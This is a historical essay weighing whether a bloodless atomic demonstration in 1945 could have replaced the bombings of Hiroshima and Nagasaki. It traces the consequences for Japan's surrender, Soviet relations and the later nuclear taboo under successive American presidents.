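In the spring of 1945, it looked as though a demonstration would use up one of very few bombs. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written in April, forecast the first uranium bomb around 1 August and the second only by the end of the year, and the plutonium design was in difficulty. By 30 July, the test had succeeded and Groves expected three or four bombs in September, three or four in October, at least five in November and seven in December.

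On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein dates the next plutonium bomb to 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than first planned. After the New Mexico test, Oppenheimer suggested that the uranium meant for the Hiroshima bomb go into several bombs of the more efficient design. This could have given the Americans more bombs, but Groves refused because it would have caused a delay.

A dud was a more lasting worry. Lawrence suggested a demonstration over lunch at the Interim Committee's meeting of 31 May, and the others rejected it partly because the bomb might fail, according to Atomic Archive. But some kind of explosion was likely. Wellerstein explains that the uranium bomb was so simple that it would probably have partly exploded even if it went wrong, and that the plutonium bomb carried charges to blow it apart if the firing mechanism failed. Groves thought that later plutonium bombs might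 go off slightly too early, but still with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Witnesses who did not know the intended yield would still have found that explosion enormous.

All three bombs of 1945 worked, but that does not prove they were reliable. A bomb that failed one time in five would still have worked three times running about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Wellerstein (2012), in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, points out that the laboratory's own calculations had put the chance of failure fairly high. *Bez roznětu* ("No ignition"), a Czech study by Ulvr (2024), treats a failed or partly successful test as one of the points where the history of the bomb could have gone differently. A failure would have mattered most over Tokyo Bay, where it might have convinced Japan's generals that the Americans were bluffing.

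### Whether Japan would have surrendered

Whether an explosion over empty ground could have ended the war depends on why Japan surrendered when it did, and historians still disagree about that. Japan's leaders learned of the destruction of Hiroshima, the Soviet declaration of war and the destruction of Nagasaki within four days.

Some writers attribute Japan's surrender mainly to the Soviet declaration of war. Yoshida and von Hippel lean this way, and regard Tsuyoshi Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* as perhaps the most authoritative account. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, Japan's Supreme Council met to discuss surrender terms within six hours of the declaration, a faster response than after Hiroshima. The writer Ward Wilson argues that the loss of two more cities is a weak explanation for the surrender, because American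 aircraft had already burned more than 60 without bringing one about.

The council may have been reacting to both the confirmation of the atomic bomb and the Soviet declaration of war. Yoshio Nishina, Japan's leading nuclear physicist, reported from Hiroshima only on 8 August that the weapon was an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union declared war that night.

Hirohito's statements suggest the opposite. Richard Frank's *Downfall*, as a reader of Wellerstein's blog summarises it, records that when the emperor explained his decision on 10 August he cited the bombs, collapsing morale and poor preparations against invasion, but not the Soviet attack. His broadcast of 15 August likewise mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet attack. However, the broadcast is not a reliable record of his motives, because it asked soldiers to lay down their arms, and defeat by a miraculous weapon was easier to admit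 than ordinary defeat. Sadao Asada combines the two explanations, arguing that the Soviet attack mattered more strategically, while the bombs were the greater surprise and gave the army a way to save face.

A third view is that Japan was already close to surrender. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. Bernstein (2023) reviewed a recent economic case that the bombing was unnecessary and found much of its data questionable.

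A demonstration might have given Japan's leaders an excuse to surrender if they wanted one, but it would have failed if it was the destruction of cities that moved them. Wellerstein doubts that it would have worked, because bombing a real city was apparently not enough by itself and a harmless explosion would probably have achieved less. The army's behaviour supports him, since leaders who played down the loss of a city could also have played down an explosion over water. After Hiroshima, they told the cabinet that the bomb might have been conventional, and told the public that a white cloth would protect them from the flash.

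Yoshida and von Hippel are a little more hopeful. Hiroshima was about 700 kilometres from Tokyo, and they think a burned forest near the capital might possibly have impressed the government as much or more. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic bombers, also thought distance mattered. On 10 August he asked for the next bomb to be dropped on Tokyo, which was already in ruins, because he cared more about the psychological effect on officials there than about destruction. He wanted to hit the city itself, so his request supports choosing a site close to Tokyo, but not a harmless one.

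A demonstration might also have come with better terms. Wellerstein (*Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?*, 2015) notes that Stimson and Churchill both urged Truman to tell the Japanese they could keep their emperor, and that Truman refused. An explosion together with that promise would have given the peace party in Tokyo a reason to surrender and terms it could accept.

### After a demonstration that failed

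If Japan had fought on, the Americans would probably have been close to bombing a city. The order of 25 July allowed commanders to drop atomic bombs as they became available. Truman stopped the atomic attacks on 10 August, but on 14 August, a few hours before Japan surrendered, he told the British ambassador that he had "no alternative" but to order one on Tokyo. By then he had learned what the bomb did to Hiroshima and had recoiled from doing it again. If he had seen only a report of trees burned in a demonstration, he might have hesitated less.

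Wellerstein's best reason for thinking otherwise is that a demonstration would have made later use look like blackmail. The Americans would have announced a terrible new weapon, shown that they had chosen not to kill with it, and then threatened to kill with it unless Japan surrendered. Officials in 1945 had not settled whether the bomb was something new in history or a more efficient way to burn cities, and secrecy let them put off deciding. A public demonstration would have amounted to admitting that the bomb was special, and dropping it on a city afterwards would have meant breaking a limit they had set themselves.

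That would have been politically damaging but would not have ruled out a demonstration. All ultimatums threaten violence, and the one Japan received in July promised destruction. Most Americans would probably have forgiven Truman. But Wellerstein's argument also implies a point in the demonstration's favour that he does not pursue. If it had set the bomb apart from other weapons from the first day, and the war had then ended without another explosion, that distinction might have been clearer in 1945 than it actually was ten years later.

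In a longer war, the United States could also have used the bomb on the battlefield. On 13 August General John Hull and one of Groves's assistants discussed by telephone how to use as many as seven bombs by the end of October. Hull wondered whether to save them for the invasion and drop them on Japanese divisions behind the beaches, two or three days before American troops landed. In Genealogies of Modernity's *Nuclear Counterfactuals* (2021), the political scientist Andrew Latham imagines a war in which the landings go badly and the Americans use poison gas, then drop atomic bombs on the garrison, and finally bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki as well. His story is invented and is not evidence of what would have happened, but together with Hull's call it suggests that battlefield use was a real danger. If armies had first used the bomb that way, it would have been harder afterwards to treat all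 nuclear weapons, including small ones, as unacceptable.

The war might also have ended without an atomic attack. Stalin had told Truman to expect Soviet entry around 15 August, and Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." Stalin brought the attack forward after Hiroshima. A demonstration with Soviet delegates present might also have hurried him, since he would have wanted to enter the war before Japan surrendered to secure the territory his allies had promised him.

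An ending like this would also have had victims. In *Oppenheimer omnibus*, the historian Rauchway argues that the likely alternative to the atomic bombs was more firebombing rather than an invasion, and that nobody can say when Japan would have surrendered. The first great fire raid on Tokyo killed more than 100,000 people in a night. In Genealogies of Modernity's *Hiroshima and Nuclear Counterfactuals*, Latham imagines that Japan surrenders without an atomic attack, the Soviet Union occupies the north of the country, and North Japan invades South Japan in 1950.

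### Stalin and the Baruch Plan

An agreement on international control would have needed Stalin's consent. He already had a bomb programme, and spies had been sending him American designs. He made the programme an urgent priority in late August 1945, about two weeks after the bombings, which suggests Hiroshima spurred him on. According to History News Network's *Did the Atomic Bomb End the Pacific War?*, he saw the bomb as a hostile act, or at least a warning, aimed partly at the Soviet Union, and was furious that his allies had left him out of the ultimatum to Japan.

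An invitation to watch a demonstration would have removed part of that grievance, but the United States would still have had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not. Stalin would have learned nearly everything about American power from a successful explosion in the desert that he learned from Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, someone at the American tests of 1946 remarked that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets", who were "not afraid".

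A demonstration might have helped most with the dispute over whether the United States should give up its bombs before or after international control was in place. The Baruch Plan let it keep them until the international authority was working. If the United States had publicly renounced the bomb in the summer of 1945, it would have moved some way towards the Soviet position before the talks began.

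On 31 May the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should try to keep its lead in atomic weapons in case relations with other powers got worse. The Franck committee's proposal therefore required a change in American policy as well as a demonstration in the desert. Without that change, the delegates would have heard a promise that the Americans did not intend to keep.

Inspection would have been harder still. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, Bush and Conant had wanted an international body with free access to all atomic laboratories and factories, and all military facilities, anywhere in the world. It is hard to imagine that dropping the first bomb on sand instead of a city would have persuaded Stalin to agree to this. Yoshida and von Hippel think that, given his paranoia, a demonstration and an offer of control would perhaps not have prevented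 the arms race. The failure of the Baruch Plan is consistent with their judgment but cannot prove it, because those talks took place after the bombings.

So the likeliest result of a demonstration is a world with an arms race, no international control and perhaps no bombed city.

### The danger of a later and larger first use

A world without the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have been more dangerous than the real one. Wellerstein partly agrees with the scientists who thought it better to "draw blood with the smaller, cruder bombs" before much larger ones arrived. He asks what people would have pointed to, without those bombings, to explain why nobody should use nuclear weapons.

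The most obvious occasion for a first use would have been the Korean War. When Chinese troops drove the Americans back from the Yalu River in 1950, General Douglas MacArthur called for air attacks on China. Farley (2016), in *Getcher Counterfactuals! Hot Counterfactuals!*, recalls that many people assumed these attacks would have to include atomic bombs, of which the United States by then had a large arsenal. After a bloodless demonstration, the president would have faced that decision without having seen photographs of children burned by an atomic bomb. A still later first use might have involved hydrogen bombs on both sides.

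The argument can hold even if a later war was unlikely. Suppose a first use in the 1950s would have killed ten times as many people as the bombings of 1945. Forgoing the bombings would then have led to more deaths on average if it raised the chance of that later use by more than 10 percentage points.

The best reply comes from Wellerstein's own history of August 1945. The bomb acquired its reputation for ending wars only when Japan surrendered. Before that, American planners had expected to need several bombs and an invasion. If Japan had surrendered because of Soviet entry or the blockade, generals in Korea would have been recommending an expensive weapon that had never won a war. The reply is weaker if the demonstration had caused the surrender, because the bomb would then have looked like a very effective threat.

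The argument also depends on when the later use would have happened. An atomic attack in 1950 would mostly have involved bombs not vastly more powerful than those of 1945, and the Soviet Union had few with which to retaliate. The attack could have been worse than Hiroshima, but it would also have produced the victims that the argument says restraint required. For hydrogen bombs to have been used first, leaders would have had to hold back in Korea without the memory of Hiroshima, then fail to hold back later, when retaliation made an attack far riskier. That could have happened, but it is a narrower danger than comparing bomb sizes alone suggests.

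People might still have learned about radiation injuries from laboratory accidents. The plutonium core intended for a third attack on Japan stayed at Los Alamos, where two physicists died of radiation sickness after separate accidents with it in 1945 and 1946. Doctors would have had these cases whatever happened in Japan. But two deaths in a secret laboratory would hardly have moved the public as a ruined city did.

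Wellerstein compares Hiroshima with the Holocaust, and says it took the Holocaust for the world to mostly renounce genocide. But horror may help create a rule without being enough to make people keep it. Governments signed a convention against genocide in 1948, and mass killings still followed in Cambodia and Rwanda.

Yoshida and von Hippel conclude that holding back at the end of a brutal war would "perhaps not" have created as strong a taboo as the destruction of the two cities did. The replies do not overturn that judgment, but they show that it depends on the belief that officials in the 1950s refrained from using nuclear weapons because they knew about the victims.

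### Why this would not justify the bombings

Even if the bombings did produce restraint, that does not prove they were right. Even Compton and Conant did not foresee decades of non-use, so that benefit cannot have been their reason for using the bomb. Justifying the attacks by that benefit also means accepting the killing of one city's people to teach everyone else a lesson, which many people would reject whatever the outcome.

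Anyone who justifies the bombing this way would also have to show that killing fewer people could not have produced the same restraint. In 1943 planners had discussed dropping the bomb on the Japanese naval base at Truk, and Wellerstein notes that in 1945 there were still military targets where fewer civilians would have died. Nagasaki is harder to defend this way than Hiroshima, because the defender has to explain what bombing a second city added. Officers on Tinian brought the second attack forward because of the weather, without consulting Washington, and it came barely three days after the first.

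Someone can believe that the bombings were justified because they shortened the war and still doubt that they affected what happened in Korea. Latham uses his imagined histories to argue that Truman had no good options and acted from neither malice nor stupidity. That claim about blame could be true whether or not a demonstration would have led to the same restraint.

### Which number decides the comparison

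A small calculation with illustrative values shows where the disagreement lies. Restraint here means that nobody uses a nuclear weapon in war for 80 years after 1945. Suppose the chance of this after the actual bombings was 60 per cent.

Now suppose that the United States holds a demonstration. Let u be the chance that it bombs a city anyway, b the chance of later restraint if it does, and n the chance of later restraint if it does not. The overall chance of restraint is then

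u × b + (1 − u) × n.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, u, that the Americans bomb a city even after a demonstration. There would then be victims, as in real history, so let the chance of later restraint, b, be the same 60 per cent. The other 50 per cent is split equally between two endings. If Japan surrenders because of the demonstration, the chance of restraint is 50 per cent. If it surrenders because of Soviet entry or blockade, the chance is 30 per cent, assuming that a bomb that had failed to impress anyone would inspire less caution. The average of the two, n, is 40 per cent. The overall chance of restraint is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 50 per cent, which is lower than the 60 per cent for the actual bombings.

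Someone who thinks a demonstration would have set the bomb apart without making it look useful might put n at 80 per cent. The table gives the overall chance of restraint for different values of u and n, with b still at 60 per cent.

| Chance that a city is bombed anyway (u) | n = 40% | n = 60% | n = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 60% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 56% | 60% | 64% |

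As long as b is 60 per cent, whether the demonstration is better or worse than the bombings depends on whether n is above or below 60 per cent. The value of u affects only the size of the difference. If the Americans would almost certainly have bombed a city anyway, the demonstration hardly matters.

If bombing a city after a demonstration would have damaged restraint, as Wellerstein's point about blackmail suggests, b might be only 50 per cent. Then even an n of 80 per cent is not enough once u is above two-thirds. With u at 80 per cent, for example, the overall chance of restraint falls to 56 per cent. So a supporter of the demonstration needs a high n and some confidence that Truman would not have gone on to bomb a city.

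Historians can say something about u from the orders and telephone calls of August 1945. They cannot observe n, because every leader who has since considered using a nuclear weapon has known about Hiroshima. The nearest evidence is what American presidents and their advisers said in private when they had the bomb and were at war but decided not to use it.

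## Why American presidents did not use the bomb again

Between 1950 and 1972, Truman, Eisenhower, Johnson and Nixon each faced a war or crisis in Asia in which the American side was losing ground to an enemy without nuclear weapons. None of them used the bomb. If they held back because of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a demonstration in place of those bombings would have removed their reason for restraint, but it might have changed little if they had other reasons.

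### What Truman learned in August 1945

The deaths in Japan seem to have affected Truman more than any of his successors. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman did not understand what he had allowed until it had happened. Groves, who ran the operation, later described the president's part as "noninterference". Truman did back Stimson in removing Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list, and Wellerstein thinks this left Truman believing they had chosen a military base over a city. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that he had told Stimson to make sure that "military objectives and soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children".

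He may not have expected a second attack so soon either. On 24 July Stimson showed him a schedule, which is among the documents that accompany Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*. It gave 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and 24 August for the next, and it left out the untested uranium bomb. A reader who did not know there were two designs would have expected one bomb in early August.

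According to Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman learned that Hiroshima was a city only on 8 August, when the Nagasaki attack was already under way. Two days later he took control of the bomb's use. Groves had just told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, in a memorandum that the next bomb would be ready early. Marshall wrote at the foot of it, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

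Wellerstein acknowledges that most scholars read the July journal differently. Truman may have been soothing his conscience, or writing for posterity. He also gave up little by ordering the halt, because Japan offered to surrender the same day. On 14 August he was ready to order an attack on Tokyo. An article published by History News Network takes the older view that Truman bombed Japan without apparent moral qualms, and quotes him calling the attack "the greatest thing in history". But he made that remark on 6 August, when the first news of Hiroshima reached his ship. If Wellerstein is right about the dates, Truman still thought the target was a military base.

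Whether the deaths changed Truman afterwards matters more here than what he believed in July, and the evidence for that is better. In a speech he drafted for a press dinner in December 1945, he defended the bombing as a way to save lives, but he also called the bomb a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings". He sent a copy to an aide inscribed "in fear and trembling". He probably would not have chosen those words if he had been content with what he had done.

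Truman had also read a long report of a bloodless explosion, Groves's account of the New Mexico test, which Stimson brought him on 21 July. According to Stimson's diary, Truman said it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence". Churchill found him "a changed man" who stood up to the Russians. The report of the desert test encouraged him, but less than three weeks later, reports from a bombed city made him stop using the bomb. However, in July he was in the middle of a war and a hard negotiation, and four days after reading the report he called the bomb "terrible" in his journal. Even so, this is the closest evidence of how a demonstration would have affected him.

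Truman objected to killing women and children before the atomic bomb was used on Japan. In August 1945 he learned that the bomb would kill them even when his advisers called the target military. After a bloodless demonstration, he could have held the same objection and still believed that a careful commander could aim an atomic bomb at soldiers, which would have been a dangerous belief during the Korean War.

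### From custody to Korea

In 1946 Truman gave custody of the bombs to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept the authority to use them for himself. The armed forces wanted custody back. In June 1948, during the Berlin crisis, the secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, complained that losing a war because the country had refused "to use the bomb for humanitarian reasons" would be a grave disservice to civilisation. Tannenwald (2009) quotes him in *Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo*. Symington would not have argued against humanitarian reasons if nobody in Washington had been taking them seriously.

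The following month, military leaders asked Truman for custody of the bombs. According to the journal of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because "it is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". So they would have to "treat this differently from rifles and cannon and ordinary things like that".

This is the clearest link in the record between the deaths in Japan and the later line between nuclear and other weapons. Truman put the bomb in a separate category because of the people it had killed. The meeting was secret, so he was not speaking to win public approval. The rule also had practical effects, since officers who did not hold the bomb could not use it on their own authority or plan around it as easily.

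Truman's horror at the bomb did far more to limit its use than its production. Tannenwald points out that he began an immense build-up of nuclear arms and put them at the centre of American defence. He also approved the hydrogen bomb, and his government's working policy was to use nuclear weapons first if necessary.

Schelling (2005), in his Nobel lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, identified the early months of the Korean War as the first occasion on which the United States might have used atomic weapons again. In November 1950, with Chinese troops pushing the Americans back, officials debated an atomic attack on China. Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*, quote a memorandum by John Emmerson, a planning adviser at the State Department. He warned that the attack would seriously damage the moral position of the United States, and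 that countries supporting the United States in Korea would denounce it. "Should the next atomic bomb be dropped on an Asiatic population," he wrote, a wave of revulsion would spread through Asia.

Emmerson's argument rests partly on Hiroshima, because a second atomic attack on Asians would have seemed part of a pattern. But governments that had joined a limited war to defend South Korea had other grounds for objecting to an atomic attack on China. They would probably have objected after a demonstration too, perhaps more loudly if the United States had publicly offered to renounce the bomb. Revulsion in Asia is harder to imagine after a demonstration, because people there would have had no city destroyed by an atomic bomb to remember.

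American commanders also could not find suitable military targets when they considered atomic attacks on North Korean and Chinese forces, according to Burr and Kimball. They would have had the same difficulty if the bomb had never killed anyone. But the lack of battlefield targets did not by itself rule out using the bomb, because commanders could have turned to Chinese cities, which Truman could not bear to attack.

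Truman's control of the bomb weakened during the Korean War. He dismissed General MacArthur, whose popularity made this risky, and transferred a small number of nuclear weapons to the military. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, explains Wellerstein's view that the two decisions formed an unspoken bargain in which the military got custody of some weapons and Truman showed that it answered to civilians. He kept sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

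Wellerstein concludes that Truman's horror is a major reason why Nagasaki was the last atomic attack. Ross admires the book but thinks it needed to trace Truman's influence into later administrations. This is a serious gap because Truman's presidency ended in January 1953, after which his feelings could contribute to restraint only through the precedent and the institutions he left.

### Eisenhower and Dulles try to make the bomb ordinary

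Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, knew as much about Hiroshima as Truman did but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" of atomic weapons. In October Dulles told the National Security Council that they had to find a way to "remove the taboo" from using them. Later that month Eisenhower approved a policy under which nuclear weapons would be as available for use as other munitions.

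Tannenwald calls this policy conventionalization and divides it into military and moral halves. On the military side, planners built small, or tactical, nuclear weapons into every service's doctrine, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe. In December 1954 NATO agreed to use them first if the Soviet Union attacked with non-nuclear forces. The weapons seemed cheaper than soldiers, and Eisenhower's government thought enemies would take American threats more seriously if the weapons looked usable.

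On the moral side, Dulles attacked what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. He compared atomic bombing with the Allied raids on German cities, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1957 that new weapons could largely confine their blast and radiation to chosen targets. This was a direct answer to Truman's reasoning in 1948 that the bomb was different because it wiped out women and children, since by that reasoning a bomb that killed only soldiers need not be treated differently from other weapons.

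Eisenhower and Dulles considered using atomic bombs in 1954 to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. They also made public nuclear threats in the crises over the islands between China and Taiwan. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

By the end of the decade, Eisenhower and Dulles had admitted that the campaign had failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the council that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would cast the country as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". The Chicago scientists had used almost the same comparison in the sentence that Army censors inked out of their report. Dulles mentioned the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who thought using such weapons was wrong for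 religious reasons. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers that the new hydrogen weapons were tremendously powerful, but not "as powerful as is world opinion today". During the Taiwan crisis that year he kept tight control of nuclear weapons, and he told the British foreign secretary that by using them "you cross a completely different line".

Burr and Kimball connect the change in Eisenhower's thinking to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces and to his better understanding of the dangers. He still supported using nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Dulles never accepted the nuclear taboo, and he kept predicting that public attitudes would change and that small nuclear weapons would become acceptable.

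Eisenhower's presidency shows that knowing about the victims was not enough to deter a leader from using the bomb. If the deaths restrained him and Dulles, they did so through allies, voters and foreign governments whose anger would have been politically damaging. By 1957, however, protests against nuclear testing had been growing for three years, so the opposition Dulles faced may have owed more to radioactive fallout than to Hiroshima.

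The remarks from 1953 are better evidence that the victims mattered than anything the two men said after 1954. The State Department was worrying about a moral stigma in April 1953, and Dulles spoke of a taboo that October. Both came before the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that set off the mass movement against testing, so that movement could not have created the stigma. The stigma could have come from the Soviet campaign against the bomb, the scale of the new weapons or Truman's refusal to use the bomb in Korea. But the bombings of Japan are the most obvious explanation, and they also gave the Soviet campaign much of its force.

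### Johnson, Nixon and Vietnam

By the Vietnam War, officials had another argument against using nuclear weapons, which was that nobody had used them for so long. When Barry Goldwater and others called for nuclear weapons in Vietnam during the 1964 election campaign, Lyndon Johnson answered, "For 19 perilous years no nation has loosed the atom against another." He warned of an uncertain path of blows and counterblows. A 1966 CIA study predicted that America's allies would feel "fundamental revulsion that the US had broken the 20-year taboo".

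Both arguments relied on a record of non-use that began in 1945, after Nagasaki, but neither required anyone to have died there. If the Americans had held a demonstration, Japan had surrendered without an atomic attack, and the record had lasted until 1964, Johnson could have said that no nation had *ever* used atomic weapons against another. That claim would have been simpler and perhaps stronger.

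By Johnson's time, the restraint no longer depended on one president's feelings, because some of his advisers had moral objections of their own. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, found the use of nuclear weapons close to unthinkable for military, political and moral reasons. Rusk later wrote that if the country had used them, "we would have worn the mark of Cain for generations to come". The two men also blocked the development of small nuclear weapons and had electronic locks fitted to existing ones.

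Richard Nixon had been Eisenhower's vice president and believed in nuclear threats. In September 1969 aides to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, drew up a plan for escalating the Vietnam War that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines to China and three mountain passes on the border with Laos. Nixon decided against escalation in early October because he feared the reaction at home, where large demonstrations were due, and abroad. He was also influenced by some of his staff, who advised caution, and by the failure of his threats to move Moscow.

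In April 1972, during a North Vietnamese offensive, Nixon asked Kissinger about bombing the dikes along the Red River. Kissinger objected that this would kill large numbers of people. Nixon replied, in a conversation recorded on the White House tapes, "I'd rather use a nuclear bomb." Kissinger muttered that this would be "too much" and seems to have added that Nixon wouldn't do it anyway. Nixon told him to think big but did not pursue the idea.

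Tannenwald reads the exchange as showing that other people's beliefs held both men back, whether or not they shared them. The nuclear targets in the 1969 plan included mountain passes, which are about as unlike Hiroshima as a target can be. A strike on one might have killed fewer people than bombing the dikes and flooding the Red River valley. If officials had cared only about the number of victims, they should have found the passes easier to bomb than the dikes. They seem to have treated any nuclear explosion as a special kind of act, however few people it might kill.

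### Four pathways to a taboo

Tannenwald describes four pathways by which the nuclear taboo developed: pressure from society, power politics, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use. She thinks they reinforced one another. A tentative taboo appeared in the 1950s and became firmer after the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war in 1962. A demonstration would have affected each pathway differently.

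Of the sources of restraint, power politics depended least on the bomb having killed people. The Soviet Union had a larger army than the West and relied less on nuclear weapons, so it stood to gain from any rule against using them. It proposed a ban regularly in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition against the bomb that collected 500 million signatures, and China's leaders joined the campaign, hoping to make an atomic attack in Korea harder. The Soviet and Chinese governments would have had the same interests after an explosion in a desert. Their case might even have been stronger if the United States had offered to renounce the bomb in front of its allies, because Soviet diplomats could have quoted the offer against every later administration.

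But Tannenwald argues that Washington could more easily have dismissed the Soviet campaign if Western activists and poorer countries had not already held similar views. People were more willing to sign a petition to ban the bomb after it had destroyed two cities than they would have been after a demonstration that flattened only trees.

The United Nations helped to set the bomb apart from conventional weapons. In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and all others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush had drafted the phrase the previous November for a statement by the American, British and Canadian governments, and his memoirs say he was thinking mainly of biological weapons. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive material, lethal chemical and biological weapons,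 and any future weapon of comparable effect. The term gave diplomats a way to express the distinction between atomic and conventional weapons, which Dulles later called false.

A demonstration would probably have put the bomb in much the same category. Bush had been recommending international inspection since 1944, and the Franck committee wanted the allied governments to take up atomic control as soon as they had seen the bomb. But a demonstration would have given people less reason to compare the bomb with poison gas. Reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan in the months after the war, and Tannenwald describes American officials worrying that people would class the bomb with gas. The War Department and Groves tried to play down the evidence. Without patients dying of radiation sickness, the bomb would have looked more like a very large explosive, at least until later tests produced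 fallout.

Repeated non-use can begin for any reason. Tannenwald's examples include deterrence, a shortage of bombs, moral scruple and chance. Each time a government holds back, it becomes easier to do so again, until people come to feel an obligation. In 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already worried about the precedent set by a single war, Korea. A demonstration could have been the first step in such a series, since it would have been meant to show that the Americans had the weapon and were not using it. But the habit would still have had to survive its early years, when a great deal depended on one man.

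Of the four pathways, the choices of individual leaders depended most on the bomb having killed people. Tannenwald writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently, "or not at all". This suggests that Hiroshima did not make restraint inevitable, since another president could have bombed the same two cities and then given atomic bombs to the Air Force as ordinary weapons. It also weakens the case that a demonstration would have produced restraint, because a Truman who knew the bomb only from the New Mexico test and a harmless demonstration might have treated it much as Eisenhower did in 1953.

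*Containing the Atom* argues that hawks such as Paul Nitze, an official who favoured a large military build-up, played a key part in the tradition of non-use. If such strategists could reach the same policy without Truman's horror, a demonstration had more ways to succeed. But Truman, not Nitze, had authority over the bomb in 1950.

Pressure from society is the most uncertain of the four. Americans were not much troubled by the bomb before the 1950s, and the largest protests were about fallout, which hydrogen bomb tests would have produced with or without the bombing of Hiroshima. But the first rally to openly demand that governments abolish the atomic bomb took place in Hiroshima in October 1949, when residents defied the rules of the American occupation.

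Tannenwald seems to think that the bombings were necessary for this restraint. History's *What if Hiroshima and Nagasaki never happened?* quotes her as saying that a major factor inhibiting American leaders was their concern about the terrible consequences, and that "this inhibition would not have existed without a first use on Japan". History gives no reference for the quotation and omits part of the middle, so the exact wording is weak evidence. But the quotation fits her 2009 chapter, where she says that fear of the weapon's power, the shock of the bombings and the qualms of leaders, above all Truman, drove the early precedents of non-use.

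If the quotation is accurate, she is speaking of only one inhibition among several. Two of the pathways she describes, power politics and repeated non-use, could have started without a bombed city. The claim is persuasive for 1950 but much less so for 1964, when officials could point to Soviet missiles and two decades of precedent.

### Explanations that do not need victims

Several scholars give the deaths at Hiroshima a smaller role, or none, in explaining the restraint. The simplest of their explanations is deterrence. Dan McCarthy, a contributor to Responsible Statecraft's *Symposium* (2025), argues that without the bomb the United States and the Soviet Union would very likely have fought a conventional war in Europe, and that NATO would now be at war with Russia. Another contributor, Andrew Bacevich, credits the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with frightening both governments into prudence.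 Nobody died of a nuclear explosion in that crisis, so his point suggests that leaders can learn caution from a near miss.

Deterrence can also explain restraint in wars where the superpowers did not fight each other directly. North Vietnam had no bomb, but its patrons did. Johnson's talk of blows and counterblows is best read as fear that a small nuclear attack might escalate, and Burr and Kimball think that Nixon, too, had to consider Soviet and Chinese responses. A defender of deterrence can therefore argue that it explains much of the restraint in Vietnam, and perhaps some of it in Korea, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949.

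Tannenwald's argument suggests that something other than deterrence protected countries that could not retaliate. Weaker countries should have been afraid to attack nuclear states if they believed those states would use their weapons whenever they safely could. Yet China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain in 1982, and Iraq fired on Israel and American forces in 1991. She suggests that the attackers may have counted on the general revulsion against nuclear use. Sweden and Switzerland once expected to acquire the bomb but decided to live without it, although neither had an American guarantee. Her argument does not show that deterrence failed between the superpowers.

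To the extent that deterrence explains the restraint, a demonstration would have served about as well as the bombings. Stalin's scientists would have built a bomb either way, and tests would have shown each side what the other had. Thakur (2025), in *The Myths Behind the Romantic Faith in the Bomb*, offers a simpler explanation, that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 because they are essentially unusable. The generals' failure to find targets for them in Korea supports this explanation. But Dulles spent years trying to make the weapons usable, and military planners included them in war plans, so it was not obvious to the people in charge that the weapons were unusable.

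Scott Sagan, a political scientist who worked on the *Atomic Aversion* survey, attributes non-use to prudence. In Tannenwald's account of his argument, leaders held back because of lasting material interests and "concerns about precedent setting". A country with many cities and strong conventional forces has good reason not to make nuclear war normal. Like Paul, Sagan calls this restraint a tradition. A taboo would be more durable, because people keep condemning a forbidden act after someone commits it.

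Tannenwald replies that the people concerned spoke of a taboo, felt obliged to observe it, and complained about it, rather than talking as if they were only being careful. Her best witness is Dulles, who wanted to get rid of the taboo and so had no motive to invent one. She also argues that the taboo might survive a violation, just as scandals in the Catholic Church did not weaken the taboo against sexually abusing children. If terrorists exploded a nuclear weapon, governments might recoil and strengthen the rule. She concedes that a deliberate attack by a great power would be a much harder test, and that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than other taboos because so few states uphold it and everyone would see a violation.

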